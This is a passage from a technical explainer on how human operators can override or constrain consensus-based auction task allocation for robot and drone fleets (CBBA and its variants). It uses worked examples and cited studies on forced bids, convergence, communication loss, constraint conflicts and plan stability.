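The order therefore lowers the score by 8 points under greedy repair, but only 4 of those are unavoidable, because no plan in which A does task 3 scores more than 26. The algorithm loses the other 4 by giving task 1 to A, whose bid of 10 is the highest left, and task 2 to B. Swapping these two tasks would lower A's score from 10 to 9 but raise B's from 3 to 8.

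An operator who sees the score fall from 30 to 22 will blame the order for the whole drop, although the order caused only half of it: a plan that followed the order could still have scored 26. In a case like this one, the ground station could calculate that figure and report it. Feldman and Ward (2026), in *Submodular Maximization over a Matroid k-Intersection*, point to classical algorithms by Edmonds and Cunningham that find the exact optimum under two matroid constraints when scores are additive, meaning that a task's score does not depend on the vehicle's other tasks. The four-task case has two such constraints, so a central computer could find the 26 without trying every plan. These algorithms no longer apply once tasks affect one another's value. Shin, Li and Segui-Gasco (2019), in *Sample Greedy Based Task Allocation for Multiple Robot Systems*, note that finding the best allocation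 is then generally NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast enough for every large case.

### Why inflated bids spoil the reported total

Suppose the operator's software enters a bid of 100 for A on task 3 and empties A's bundle so that the bid takes effect. A then bids 100 on task 3 and 10 on task 1, and B bids 5 on task 4 and 3 on task 2. A display that adds up the winning bids now shows 118, up from 30 before the order. That is a gain of 88, although the order lowered the plan's real score by 8. For the same plan, the display would show 27.5 with a forced bid of 9.5, and 1,018 with a forced bid of 1,000. The operator therefore can't use this total to compare two orders, or even to tell whether an order made the plan worse.

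The fix is to keep the bid separate from the score. Bid warping, as described by Johnson and colleagues, already does this by letting a vehicle rank tasks by one number and announce another. I-CBBA vehicles also calculate each task's true gain before the override replaces it, so the software could save those gains and display their total. The version of I-CBBA that Guillet and colleagues published puts the forced number in the shared list of winning bids.

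A forced bid can also hide that an order is impossible. A robot that lacks the skill for a task bids 0, which normally keeps it from winning. The operator's higher-priority bid replaces the 0, so the robot can win a task it cannot do. The simulated operator in the I-CBBA tests bid only for capable robots, but a person under pressure might not check. Johnson and colleagues score any assignment that breaks a constraint, such as a fuel limit, at minus infinity, and a forced bid would replace that score too. The software should check whether the vehicle can carry out the order before entering any bid.

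### What survives of the 50 percent guarantee

CBBA's guarantee compares its plan with the best plan possible, and an order may rule that plan out. A two-line example shows how bad this can get:

- A has room for one task. Task 1 is worth 1,000 to it and task 2 is worth 1, and no other vehicle can do either.
- The operator orders A to do task 2, and the score falls from 1,000 to 1.

The 1,000 could be any larger number, so a plan with a forced assignment is not guaranteed to keep any fixed fraction of the original optimum. A better algorithm would not help, because 1 is already the best score possible with that assignment.

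A guarantee does survive against the best plan that honors the order. Fixing part of a plan leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. In the four-task case, three tasks remain, A has one place left and B has two. Nematollahi, Vladu and Zhao (2025), in *Fixed-Parameter Tractable Submodular Maximization over a Matroid*, use the general form of this fact. If $O$ is the part already fixed, the permitted ways to complete the plan still form a matroid, which mathematicians call the *contraction* of the original one. The score of a set $X$ of further assignments becomes

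$$f'(X) = f(X \cup O)$$

Gains that diminish under $f$ also diminish under $f'$, because $f'$ only measures them from a later starting point. The greedy guarantees therefore apply to the remaining tasks. In two common cases, the greedy plan achieves at least half the optimal value of $f'$.

When scores are additive and each vehicle has a limit on its tasks, the best plan is worth at most twice the greedy plan. Greedy always makes the highest-scoring assignment still available. If the best plan gives task $j$ to vehicle $i$ and the greedy plan doesn't, greedy had either already given $j$ to another vehicle at a score at least as high, or already filled $i$'s list with tasks that each score at least as high for $i$. Each greedy assignment can therefore displace at most two assignments from the best plan, one by using up the task and one by using up a place in the vehicle's list, and it scores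 at least as much as either of them.

In the four-task case, a single greedy assignment causes both kinds of loss. Giving task 1 to A for 10 prevents B from doing it for 8 and uses the slot in which A could have done task 2 for 9. The greedy plan recovers some of that loss by giving task 2 to B for 3.

When scores are submodular and the only limit is one vehicle per task, the case that Shin and colleagues treat as a single matroid, the greedy plan can be compared with the best plan by giving every vehicle its tasks from both, even if two vehicles then do the same task. If extra tasks never lower a score, this combined workload is worth at least as much as the best plan. It is also worth at most twice the greedy plan. When greedy assigned task $j$, the vehicle that does $j$ in the best plan could have taken it, but would have gained no more than the vehicle that received it. Since gains diminish,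 adding $j$ after that vehicle has all its greedy tasks gains no more than it would have then. Adding all the best plan's tasks therefore adds at most the sum of the gains from the greedy assignments, which is the greedy plan's total score.

That argument fails when gains diminish and lists are also limited, because the vehicle's list may already have been full when greedy assigned $j$. The guarantee therefore stays at one third.

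The forced task itself has to go back into the total. Let $v$ be its score, $R$ the most that the remaining tasks could add, and $G$ what greedy adds. In the cases where greedy reaches one half,

$$v + G \;\ge\; v + \tfrac{1}{2}R \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}(v + R)$$

and $v + R$ is the score of the best plan that honors the order. In the four-task case $v$ is 4 and $R$ is 22, so the guarantee promises at least 15 points, and greedy repair delivers 22.

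The last step fails if $v$ is negative, for instance because the operator sends a drone to a task worth less than the fuel needed to reach it. If $v$ is −6 and the remaining tasks could add 10, the greedy algorithm may add only 5. The plan then scores −1 when 4 was possible. Extra tasks can also lower a score, as in Shin and colleagues' example of a robot with so many targets to watch that it spends its time traveling between them. For scores like that, they have each robot consider only a random sample of the tasks, which guarantees a quarter of the optimum on average.

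All of this assumes that the vehicles put every remaining task back up for auction and calculate their gains with the forced task already in place. Reserving the task ensures the second condition. A forced bid ensures it only if the bid is high enough for the task to enter the bundle first. With a bid of 9.5 on task 3, A would add task 1 before task 3, and if task 3 made task 1 less valuable, A's bid on task 1 would be too high.

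### I-CBBA in simulation

Guillet and colleagues tested intercession with 4 robots and 50 tasks on a 20-by-20 grid. Each task was to visit a location, which any robot could do. On arrival, the robot might discover a second job, either making an observation or delivering supplies, and each robot could do only one of the two. The robots knew 5 of the locations at the start and learned of the other 45 during the run, from nearest to farthest.

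Plain CBBA sends the closest robot. If that robot lacks the skill for the job it discovers, another has to make the trip later. The simulated operator could foresee some of these jobs, and bid very high on behalf of every robot that could do both the visit and the job that followed. The robots then settled among themselves which would go. Guillet and colleagues varied how often the operator intervened, from 0 to 100 percent of tasks in 10-point steps, over 880 runs.

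Intervention achieved its aim of having the robot that visited a location also do the job there. In the scenario where CBBA did worst, this happened only 3 percent of the time. With full intervention, it averaged between about 76 and 89 percent across scenarios. The total delay between discovering these jobs and finishing them fell by at least two thirds in every test, and by 85 percent in the best case. The robots traveled about as far as before, and in one scenario they took 7.3 percent fewer steps.

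Visits often happened later because robots passed over nearby locations to reach ones that suited their skills. In most scenarios, the total delay for visits and jobs together still fell by 24 to 30 percent. In the most unbalanced scenario, 39 locations needed one skill, 1 needed the other and 10 needed neither. There, the delay before visits rose by 460 percent, and plain CBBA's total delay was 17.2 percent lower. Guillet and colleagues attribute this to fleets in which only one robot had the skill that most jobs required. The operator's bids sent nearly everything to that robot while the others had little to do.

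In that scenario too, the operator correctly foresaw which robot suited each job, but did not account for how long the jobs would wait for that robot. A person who directs tasks one at a time could easily make the same mistake, since each order looks sensible by itself.

These results are better evidence for the value of the information than for the value of intercession. The simulated operator was a program whose job predictions were always right, and the robots might have done as well with the same predictions in their score function. The tests did not include a mistaken operator, whose bids would have carried just as much weight. The simulated operator also steered tasks toward groups of suitable robots, and the tests did not cover single orders like the one to A.

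The number of messages the robots exchanged rose roughly in proportion to how often the operator intervened. Each message is also larger than in plain CBBA. For 4 robots and 50 tasks, a CBBA robot's record of bids, winners and timestamps holds 104 numbers. I-CBBA adds a bid and a priority level for every robot-task pair, which is at least 400 more numbers. An implementation could send only changed entries, but the message count alone understates the load on a weak radio link.

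### Does I-CBBA still converge?

Guillet and colleagues say, without a separate proof, that I-CBBA inherits CBBA's convergence guarantee because intercession changes the bids but not the procedure for comparing them. This is correct for a single order that stays in force while the vehicles bid. The guarantee requires that bids not rise as a bundle grows, and a fixed forced bid cannot rise. If the other bids met this condition before the order, they still meet it afterwards.

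Their simulations could not have revealed a problem with this condition, because a robot's own bid depended only on its distance from the task and so never rose as its bundle grew.

When scores depend on the route, an order can cause endless bidding in a fleet whose bidding had always ended before. Vehicle P from the earlier example values task 1 at 10 and, once it has task 1, task 2 at 12. If Q is too far away for either task to be worth anything to it, P takes both and the bidding ends. The operator then orders Q to do a third task, close to the other two. With that task on its route, Q values task 2 at 10 and, once it has task 2, task 1 at 12. These are the values that made P and Q cycle in the earlier example, so the bidding on tasks 1 and 2 never ends, while Q keeps the forced task throughout.

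Q's bid for task 2 rises from 0 to 10, so CBBA offered no guarantee for these scores even before the order, and the claim of inheritance is, strictly speaking, still true. But an operator who had seen this fleet agree on every earlier plan would have no reason to expect a cycle. Bid warping would prevent it, and anyone who combines intercession with scores that depend on the route should include it.

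Guillet and colleagues also don't say how the software should resolve ties between bids of equal priority, although they assume it does so systematically. The obvious rules both fail. If the larger bid wins, an operator who has entered 100 can never lower it to 50. If the most recently received bid wins, two vehicles that hold different versions of an order, such as 100 and 50, will swap them at every exchange. The vehicles need a record of when the operator issued each bid. CBBA's timestamps record the last contact with each vehicle instead, and I-CBBA adds no timestamp for overrides.

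The operator can also keep a fleet from settling on an assignment by changing orders too often. CBBA limits the number of rounds needed to reach agreement, counted from the last change. A and B may need up to four rounds, so an operator who revises an order every three rounds has no guarantee that they will ever agree.

### When the order reaches only part of the fleet

If the robots lose contact with the operator, for example when the radio link is jammed, I-CBBA keeps the last forced bid active because no robot has the priority to replace it. This is often what the operator would want. But if A finds its way to task 3 blocked, its own bid drops to zero while the operator's bid of 100 still counts, so A keeps winning a task it cannot reach.

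Multiplied bids also go out of date. Drone C keeps its bid of 80 for the delivery and B keeps its bid of 60, even if B is now much closer. Tasks that arrive after the link fails get only the robots' own, much lower bids, so the drones will add the old tasks to their bundles first, whether or not those tasks are still urgent. Guillet and colleagues mention conditional rules as a possible refinement. For example, an order could expire after ten minutes or lapse if the robot reports that its route is blocked.

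More complicated failures occur when some vehicles have received the order and others haven't. CBBA handles this well as long as the vehicles can still communicate. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) showed that vehicles with different information still reach a plan without conflicts. If the operator bids on A's behalf and only A receives the order, B receives A's higher bid at the next exchange and gives up task 3.

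Suppose the link between A and B is down as well. A receives the order, drops task 2 and sets off for tasks 1 and 3. B still has tasks 3 and 4 and has received no update that task 2 is free. Both vehicles go to task 3, and task 2 goes undone.

If the order reaches only B, the result depends on whether the software entered it as a reservation or a forced bid. With a reservation, B removes task 3 from its plan, A carries on with tasks 1 and 2, and nobody does task 3. With a forced bid, B keeps bidding 6 for task 3 until A claims it, so the original plan stays in place and the order takes effect only after the link returns. The forced bid is safer if leaving a task undone is the worst outcome.

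The vehicles could also wait to act on an order until all of them have confirmed it. Johnson and colleagues discuss the choice between waiting and acting on local information, for planning information in general. Waiting keeps the vehicles consistent, but in a broken network the last confirmation may never come. Acting on local information is faster but causes conflicts until the new information has spread.

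Such conflicts occur even in simulations without an operator. *Decentralized Task Allocation in Lossy Networks* (2019) found that under realistic network conditions, the asynchronous version of CBBA departs from its theoretical behavior. According to *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, evaluations of that version have found both duplicate assignments and tasks that no robot took. In that paper's own trials, four robots divided ten targets before setting off. As communication got worse, asynchronous CBBA and two other methods became unstable or stopped producing viable allocations, while another two stayed stable in every condition tested. When an operator also sends an order, that message can be lost too.

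The operator's reason for giving an order determines which vehicle most needs to receive it. If the operator wants A at task 3 because A has the better camera, the order only has to reach A. If B misses it and also visits task 3, that wastes some fuel. In the earthquake example, the operator gives the delivery to drone B to keep the heavy ground robot out of an unstable building. If that order reaches only the drone, the supplies arrive but the ground robot still drives into the building. The display should show such an order as pending until the ground robot confirms that it has dropped the task.

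## Adding a constraint the planner did not have

Suppose smoke has made B useless on task 3. The operator can order A to do the task, as in the previous section, or can give the planner the reason by setting B's score for task 3 to 0. If the vehicles then bid again, A takes tasks 1 and 2 as before, which fills its list, and B takes task 4. B gains nothing from task 3, so nobody does it. The scores below count any work by B on task 3 as worthless:

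| What the operator enters | A's tasks | B's tasks | Nobody's | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | none | 24 |
| B scores 0 on task 3 | 1, 2 | 4 | 3 | 24 |
| A must do task 3 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 | none | 22 |
| Best plan | 2, 3 | 1, 4 | none | 26 |

If the operator enters nothing, the planner reports a total of 30 points, but 6 of those come from a trip on which B will see only smoke. Entering that fact corrects the total and saves B the trip, but task 3 still isn't done. With the order, task 3 gets done, and the plan scores 2 points less than the one that leaves it out.

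An operator may still want task 3 done, perhaps because someone could be trapped there. A's score of 4 then understates the task's value, and the operator can correct that too by raising the score above 9. This adds task 3 to A's list and produces the same plan as the order. But if a third vehicle with a better camera arrives, it can outbid A for the task, whereas an order would keep A on it.

Neither edit produces the best plan, because the greedy procedure never lets A leave task 1 to B. A central computer that solved this small case exactly would need only the fact, not an order, to reach 26 with task 3 done.

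A new fact can also lower a score without ruling out the assignment. If thin smoke lowers B's score on task 3 from 6 to 3, the original plan is still worth 27, more than any plan in which A does the task. Moving task 3 to A gives a higher total only if B's score falls below 2. The planner makes this comparison if the operator enters the new score, but an operator who orders A to do the task has to make it without the planner's help.

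Entering the fact is usually better when it affects several decisions, or when the operator has no view on which vehicle should go. An order is better when the planner has no way to represent the fact, when the operator wants one particular vehicle, or when there is no time to work out a number. A wrong order spoils one assignment and whatever the planner rearranges around it, while a no-fly zone that someone forgot to delete distorts every later plan.

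### Rules for one vehicle at a time

How hard it is for CBBA to handle a new constraint depends mainly on whether a vehicle can check the constraint alone. Whitten and colleagues call a constraint agent-specific if it limits one vehicle's options regardless of what the others do. Their examples are missing equipment, time windows, speed and turning limits, and fuel.

CBBA handles constraints such as sensor requirements and no-fly zones when a vehicle calculates its bids, so the auction stays the same. A drone without the right sensor scores the task at 0, and a drone facing a no-fly zone bases its bid on the longer route around it.

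Only B needs the message about a broken sensor on B, but every vehicle that might cross a no-fly zone needs to be told about it. A vehicle that has not received the update will bid as if the route through the zone were open, may win tasks with bids that are too high, and will then fly that route.

Adding a no-fly zone does not necessarily break the condition that bids must not rise. If vehicles always take the shortest permitted route, going directly to a place still never takes longer than going through another place first. The falling rewards that Johnson and colleagues describe therefore still have diminishing gains. Scores that subtract fuel costs already lacked that property and need bid warping with or without the zone.

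### Rules that link vehicles

Other rules link one vehicle's task to another's. For example, one robot must lift a beam while another pulls a survivor out, and neither should go without the other. Or a drone must photograph a bridge before a ground robot crosses it. Whitten and colleagues call such constraints *coupled*. Plain CBBA handles only one kind, the rule that two vehicles may not do the same task. It cannot make a vehicle's bid depend on whether another vehicle has taken a different task.

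Coupled rules can also remove the basis for CBBA's performance guarantee. A "both or neither" rule permits a pair of tasks but forbids either task alone, which a matroid constraint cannot do. An "either but not both" rule that covers a single pair leaves the guarantee unaffected, because the two tasks behave like two versions of one task. The guarantee loses its basis when one task excludes several others that could all go ahead together.

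The extension by Whitten and colleagues, coupled-constraint CBBA (CCBBA), groups linked tasks into *activities* and stores the relation between each pair of tasks in a table. Each entry is a number indicating whether one task needs the other, the two exclude each other, or they are independent. Higher numbers mark alternatives, such as a task that needs either of two others. The table determines when a vehicle may bid.

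When one task depends on another but not the reverse, CCBBA uses *pessimistic bidding*. A vehicle may bid for the dependent task only once the other task has a winner. If that winner later drops out, the vehicle gives up the dependent task and every task it added afterwards.

In the four-task case, suppose the smoke still blinds B and the operator adds that task 4 is useful only if somebody does task 3. Plain CBBA gives task 4 to B and calculates a score of 24, although the plan is now worth 19. Under pessimistic bidding, B cannot bid for task 4 because task 3 has no winner. B stays idle and the score is 19 again, while the best plan is still worth 26. The rule saves B a wasted trip, but it cannot get A to take task 3, because A's bid leaves out the 5 points B could then earn.

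Pessimistic bidding would fail if two tasks needed each other, since each vehicle would wait for the other to bid first. CCBBA therefore uses *optimistic bidding* for such tasks:

1. A vehicle may bid for one half of the pair before the other half has a winner.
2. It counts the rounds in which its partner task stays empty.
3. When the count reaches a set limit, it releases the task and everything it added after it, and uses up one of its attempts.
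4. When it has no attempts left, it may bid only if other vehicles have already taken every task that this one needs.

For larger groups, a vehicle has a separate, usually larger allowance for joining a group that already has at least one member. Whitten and colleagues warn that a short limit discourages vehicles from taking linked tasks, while a long one slows agreement. With a limit of five rounds and three attempts, a vehicle can spend fifteen rounds holding a place for a partner that never joins.

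When tasks exclude each other, a vehicle that bids on one has to outbid the current winner of every task it would rule out. The vehicle compares its bid with each of those winning bids separately, so a task worth 10 can displace five mutually compatible tasks worth 9 each.

To follow timing rules, the vehicles also share their planned start times. Two vehicles may still choose incompatible times in the same round. If one task depends on the other, the vehicle with the dependent task releases it and can bid again with a new time. If the tasks depend on each other, the vehicle that would arrive earlier in its task's time window gives way. Whitten and colleagues assume that rewards fall with time, so the later vehicle would already have planned to arrive sooner if it could.

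Whitten and colleagues tested the method in a simulated military mission with 16 aircraft and up to 75 tasks. A strike needed an armed aircraft and a sensor aircraft to arrive within 20 seconds of each other, and a third aircraft could assess the damage at least a minute after the strike ended. Plain CBBA could not represent these links between tasks, so they used fixed time windows as an approximation.

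Plain CBBA and CCBBA assigned about the same number of tasks. But as activities multiplied, CBBA assigned more and more tasks that vehicles could not carry out because a partner was missing. CBBA's score leveled off beyond about ten activities, while CCBBA's kept rising. CCBBA needed more computation, and its message traffic grew roughly in proportion to the number of tasks, while CBBA's stayed about constant. The rules were in place from the start, so the test does not show how much a fleet would have to rearrange its assignments if an operator added a rule halfway through.

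### Changing what counts as a good plan

An operator can also edit the score function itself. Many score functions are weighted sums,

$$S = \sum_k w_k f_k$$

where each $f_k$ measures one goal, such as area searched or fuel saved, and $w_k$ is its weight. Only the ratios between weights matter. Doubling all of them doubles every bid and moves no task. If every $f_k$ has diminishing gains, so does any sum with weights of zero or more, and changing the weights cannot start a cycle of bids. But a total from before the change is not comparable with one from after it, so a higher number does not mean a better plan.

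*Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) tested this kind of edit with 30 people using a version of OPS-USERS. Each participant supervised four vehicles that searched for ten hidden targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones when the rules allowed.

The planner could pursue five goals: covering area, carrying out the operator's search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. One group of participants had fixed weights, another could prioritize one goal at a time, and a third could select any combination. A selected goal had a weight of 1 and an unselected goal had a weight of 0.05, except that destroying hostile targets had a weight of 0 when unselected, so that the planner would not schedule strikes without permission.

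Everyone flew two 20-minute missions. In one the instructions stayed the same, and in the other they changed every five minutes. The groups did not differ significantly in overall mission performance. Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, gives the averages:

| | Fixed weights | One goal at a time | Any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area covered, same instructions | 60.6% | 62.0% | 64.3% |
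| Area covered, changing instructions | 59.5% | 61.1% | 62.7% |
| Targets found, same instructions | 72% | 87% | 84% |
| Targets found, changing instructions | 90% | 91% | 89% |
| Time targets tracked, same instructions | 89.5% | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Time targets tracked, changing instructions | 87.5% | 85.0% | 88.5% |

With ten people per group, the experiment could have missed a real difference as large as the gap between 72 and 87 percent. But that gap appeared when the instructions stayed the same, the condition in which adjustable weights should help least. When the instructions changed, the groups found almost equal numbers of targets.

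The weights did affect how people worked. People who could choose one goal found more new targets than either other group in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when they were told to look for them. They also changed the weights an average of 28 times per mission, compared with 12 for people who could combine goals. Three of them destroyed a target while the rules forbade it, which nobody in the other groups did. Clare and colleagues suggest that the frequent switching made errors more likely, though three violations are too few to be sure.

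People who could combine goals rated their own performance and confidence highest and answered some questions about the mission faster or more accurately. They were no more satisfied with the planner's plans than other people were, and one wrote, "I had to trick it into doing things".

Operators with fixed weights had to enter false information to cancel a strike. For the first ten minutes of the changing mission they were not allowed to destroy anything, but the software gave them no way to enter this rule or to stop the planner from scheduling strikes. To cancel one, they had to relabel the hostile target as "unknown". All ten did this at least once, and many never changed the label back after the rules allowed strikes. Clare blamed poor design and training, and left this group out of the comparison of targets destroyed in that mission.

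### When no plan satisfies every request

CBBA does not report that a set of requests is impossible. If the operator uses high bids to order A to do tasks 1, 2 and 3, but A can do only two of them, the third goes to B without any warning. A task that no vehicle can do stays unassigned, and the operator cannot distinguish it from a task that was not worth the fuel. One participant in the experiment by Clare and colleagues complained that tasks went unassigned while vehicles seemed to be idle.

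A planner that checks the requests together can detect the contradiction. *HECTOR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for supervising large robot fleets that accepts four kinds of request: add a mission, cancel one, change a mission's deadline or priority, or assign particular robots to a mission. The system divides the work among teams by search rather than by auction, then chooses each team's members by solving an optimization problem in which $b_{ik}$ is 1 if robot $i$ joins team $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. Locking an assignment fixes $b_{ik}$ at 1, and forbidding one fixes it at 0.

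Each team has a minimum and a maximum number of robots for every skill it needs. A lock can therefore fail because it takes robots that another team needs or puts too many on its own team. It can also fail because a locked robot is in the middle of a task, which HECTOR will not interrupt. If HECTOR cannot satisfy all the requests together, it reports the type of constraint that failed and the missions or robots involved, then waits for the operator to revise the requests.

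Wang and colleagues show one such conflict in a simulation with 80 robots. At 140 seconds, the operator raised the priority of one task and assigned ten robots of a certain type to a different task. That left too few robots of that type for the urgent task, so the system asked the operator which command to carry out, and the operator chose the urgent task. Replanning took at most 0.87 seconds during the mission, so the delay in such a conflict would come mainly from the operator. The example shows that the warning works, but the study did not measure how quickly or how well people respond to it.

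A warning is more useful if it lists only requests that really conflict. Suppose the operator has given four orders in the four-task case:

- A does task 1.
- A does task 2.
- A does task 3.
- B does task 2.

The three orders to A conflict with its limit of two tasks. The two orders about task 2 conflict with the rule that only one vehicle may do a task. Each group is an *irreducible* conflicting set, because removing any one member leaves the rest consistent. Withdrawing "A does task 1" resolves only the conflict over A's limit, but withdrawing "A does task 2" resolves both and leads to the plan worth 22.

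A computer can find an irreducible set by leaving out one request at a time. If the remaining requests still conflict, it discards the one it left out. Otherwise, it puts that request back. Going through the list above in order, it removes the orders for tasks 1 and 3 and keeps the two about task 2. This takes only one check per request, but the result is not always the smallest conflicting set, which can take much longer to find.

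In *Lifelong Robot Recomposition via Persistent Categorical Modeling*, Swanbeck and Pryor (2026) use irreducible sets for a single search-and-rescue robot that works out which hardware and software it needs. In one test they gave the robot a $500 budget, although its plan required a $20,000 laser scanner. The solver picked out the scanner's cost from 94 constraints in 0.08 seconds, whereas a standard planner reported only that the problem was unsolvable.

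The solver can also calculate the smallest change that would make a plan possible. It gives each requirement $r$ that may bend an allowance $\delta_r$, the amount by which the plan may fall short of it, and minimizes

$$\sum_r w_r \delta_r$$

while keeping all the other constraints. In the test it proposed raising the budget by $19,860 after 11.4 seconds. Repeated runs of the standard planner reached the same figure in 19.6 seconds, but only after someone had told it that the budget was the thing to change. Swanbeck and Pryor have the robot report the cause and wait for approval before it relaxes anything.

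The weights $w_r$ determine which requirement is relaxed, and people do not apply the same weights in every mission. Gupta, Borst and Mulder (2022), in *Human Performance in Solving Multi-UAV Over-Constrained Dynamic Vehicle Routing Problems*, asked 16 students and staff at Delft University of Technology to reroute delivery drones when no plan could meet every constraint. The drones were supposed to serve all customers, return before their batteries ran out, and avoid having too many land at the depot at once. They carried medical supplies for a rescue operation in some scenarios and coffee beans in others.

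When the drones were delivering medical supplies, participants served as many customers as they could, even if drones ran out of power or too many arrived at the depot at once. When the drones were delivering coffee, participants made sure they returned and left some customers without a delivery. Nobody had told participants to treat the two missions differently. Some who sacrificed a drone planned its route so that it would fail on the last leg, close to the depot, where someone could pick it up. Participants also tended to sacrifice the smaller drones first.

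The rescue missions took more mental effort than the coffee missions but fewer mouse clicks. Gupta and colleagues explain that participants accepted a workable rescue plan but kept adjusting the coffee routes to improve them. These were five-minute simulations in which losing a drone carried no penalty, so professional operators might protect their equipment more. Still, a planner that always made concessions in the same order would have gone against most participants' choices in one of the two missions. Gupta and colleagues recommend that the operator adjust the goals and constraints, and an algorithm then find the best plan within them.

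### From a sentence to a constraint

Operators find it easier to say "keep the drones away from the school" than to edit a table of constraints, and language models can now do much of the translation. In *CRAFT* (2026), a language model turns a plain-language routing request into a structured query for a conventional solver. The best of the three models tested got the whole query right for 95.5 percent of requests, and the worst did so for 83.1 percent. Battery figures and loosely described places caused the most errors.

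Even at the best rate, if an operator gives ten such instructions during a mission, the software has a 37 percent chance of misreading at least one, assuming errors are independent.

Numeric constraints are a wider problem. Many systems translate instructions into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for planning problems. According to *PIP-LLM* (2025), a study of multi-robot teams, limits on energy and other resources are hard to express in PDDL, and the solvers that handle them are underdeveloped. *PIP-LLM* therefore combines PDDL with integer programming, which optimizes whole-number choices such as which robot does which task.

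A translation can also be too strict. *CRAFT* treats every requirement as a hard constraint, so it rejects a route that misses one requested stop just as it rejects one that drains the battery. The participants in Delft would not have accepted that in either mission. The software has to recognize that a sentence such as "try to be back by noon" expresses a preference.

*Natural-Language to Nav2* (2026) describes the errors in more detail. It tested four small language models that turned commands into sets of navigation rules for a robot, and counted the wrong sets that the system accepted. There were 40 in all, making up 15.7 percent of accepted sets for the weakest model and 2.1 percent for the best. In 25 of them, the model had added a restriction that nobody asked for, which can force a detour or block a route. In 6, it had left out a keep-out zone or an instruction to avoid people.

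An operator has a fair chance of noticing an added restriction, because a vehicle takes a strange route or the planner finds no plan. But a missing keep-out zone makes the planning problem easier, so a check for contradictions will not catch it. The new plan may stay outside the zone by chance and look correct until the next replan sends a drone through the zone. The software should therefore draw the zone on the map and ask the operator to confirm it before the vehicles start bidding.

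## Keeping the rest of the schedule stable after an edit

Once an order or a new constraint reaches the vehicles, they bid again, and tasks the operator never mentioned can move to different vehicles. An operator who moves one task usually wants the others to stay the same, if only because people on the ground may be expecting a particular drone at a particular time.

### How one edit spreads

Suppose vehicle V has room for four tasks and added tasks 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order. Vehicle W has room for two and holds tasks 5 and 6, and vehicle X holds task 7. A task's score does not depend on the vehicle's other tasks:

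| Vehicle | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Task 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| W | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The operator takes task 2 from V and gives it to a crewed helicopter. V also releases tasks 3 and 4, because it added them after task 2, and then wins both back with the same bids. It now has a free place, so it bids 6 on task 5 and beats W's 5. W releases task 6 along with task 5, takes task 6 back, and fills its own free place by bidding 3 to win task 7, which was X's only task.

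The operator edited one task. Three others went back up for bidding and returned to the same vehicle, two changed vehicles, and X has no tasks left. The six remaining tasks now score 38, compared with 36 if none had moved. The score function includes that 2-point difference but has no penalty for giving two vehicles new plans.

When gains diminish, releasing the later tasks helps. Johnson, Ponda and colleagues (2011) point out in *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* that V's old bids for those tasks may be too low once task 2 is gone. If V kept those bids, another vehicle could win a task that V should do.

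Most changes do not spread this far. In a simulation by Johnson and colleagues, eight vehicles sent 956 messages to divide 35 tasks that arrived together. When tasks arrived one at a time, assigning each one took only about 50 messages, because usually only a couple of vehicles competed for it. Adding a task disrupts the plan only mildly, though, because no vehicle has to give up a task it already has.

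### Three faults with different causes

The cascade above is a case of needless reshuffling, in which tasks change vehicles for little or no gain.

The planner can also undo the operator's edit. In the four-task case from the earlier sections, suppose the software treats the order "A does task 3" as a one-time move, without a reservation or a lasting forced bid. A then holds tasks 1 and 3, B holds 2 and 4, and the plan scores 22. At the next full replan, the vehicles bid their usual scores and return to the old plan, which scores 30. The planner reports a gain of 8 points, and the operator has to give the order again.

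Vehicles can also switch back and forth between tasks over small differences in score. Suppose two drones are about equally well placed to inspect a target, and the planner scores them at 6.1 and 5.9, then at 5.9 and 6.1 after the next sensor reading. Each replan turns both drones around. Engineers call this *churning*. *Real-time Multi-UAV Task Assignment in Dynamic and Uncertain Environments* (Bertuccelli, Choi and colleagues, 2009) explains that a planner that reacts immediately to every noisy reading follows the sensor errors. The paper also suggests that constant reassignment leads operators to make more mistakes, but it does not test this.

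### Counting the changes

*Plan stability* is how much of the old plan survives in the new one. The simplest measure counts the tasks that changed hands. Chen and Deng (2026), in *From Perception to Symbolic Task Planning*, use it for robots that assemble a timber wall alongside people:

$$d(P, P_0) = \left|\{\, i \in T \cap T_0 : \Gamma_i \neq \Gamma_i^0 \,\}\right|$$

$\Gamma_i$ is the set of robots assigned to part $i$ in the new plan $P$, and $\Gamma_i^0$ is the set assigned to it in the old plan $P_0$. $T$ and $T_0$ are the sets of parts ready to install under $P$ and $P_0$, so a part that appears in only one of them doesn't count.

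This measure misses changes in order and timing. If a drone visits the clinic after the bridge instead of before it, $d$ is zero, but the staff at the clinic will notice. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating LLMs and Digital Twins for Adaptive Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Construction*, therefore keep two counts for tasks that have not yet started:

$$\Delta x = \sum_i \sum_r |x_{ir} - x_{ir}^0|, \qquad \Delta t = \sum_i \left(|s_i - s_i^0| + |e_i - e_i^0|\right)$$

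where $x_{ir}$ is 1 if robot $r$ works on task $i$, $s_i$ and $e_i$ are the task's start and end times, and a zero marks the old plan. Moving a task from one robot to another adds 2 to $\Delta x$, because one robot loses it and another gains it. Delaying a task by an hour adds two hours to $\Delta t$.

Neither measure separates the changes an operator ordered from the ones that followed. In the four-task case, when the operator orders A to do task 3, greedy repair moves two tasks, task 3 by order and task 2 as a consequence. The best plan that honors the order scores 26 instead of 22 and is just as stable, since B takes task 1, A keeps task 2, and only one task moves besides task 3. Greedy repair misses this plan. Once the vehicles have adopted the plan worth 22, switching to the better one means swapping tasks 1 and 2, so looking for a better repair before the vehicles act on the first one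 can avoid two more changes.

### How many tasks to release

When something changes, the vehicles can keep all their tasks, release all of them, or release some. Suppose that A holds tasks 1 and 2, B holds tasks 3 and 4, and a fifth task appears that only A can do, for 20 points:

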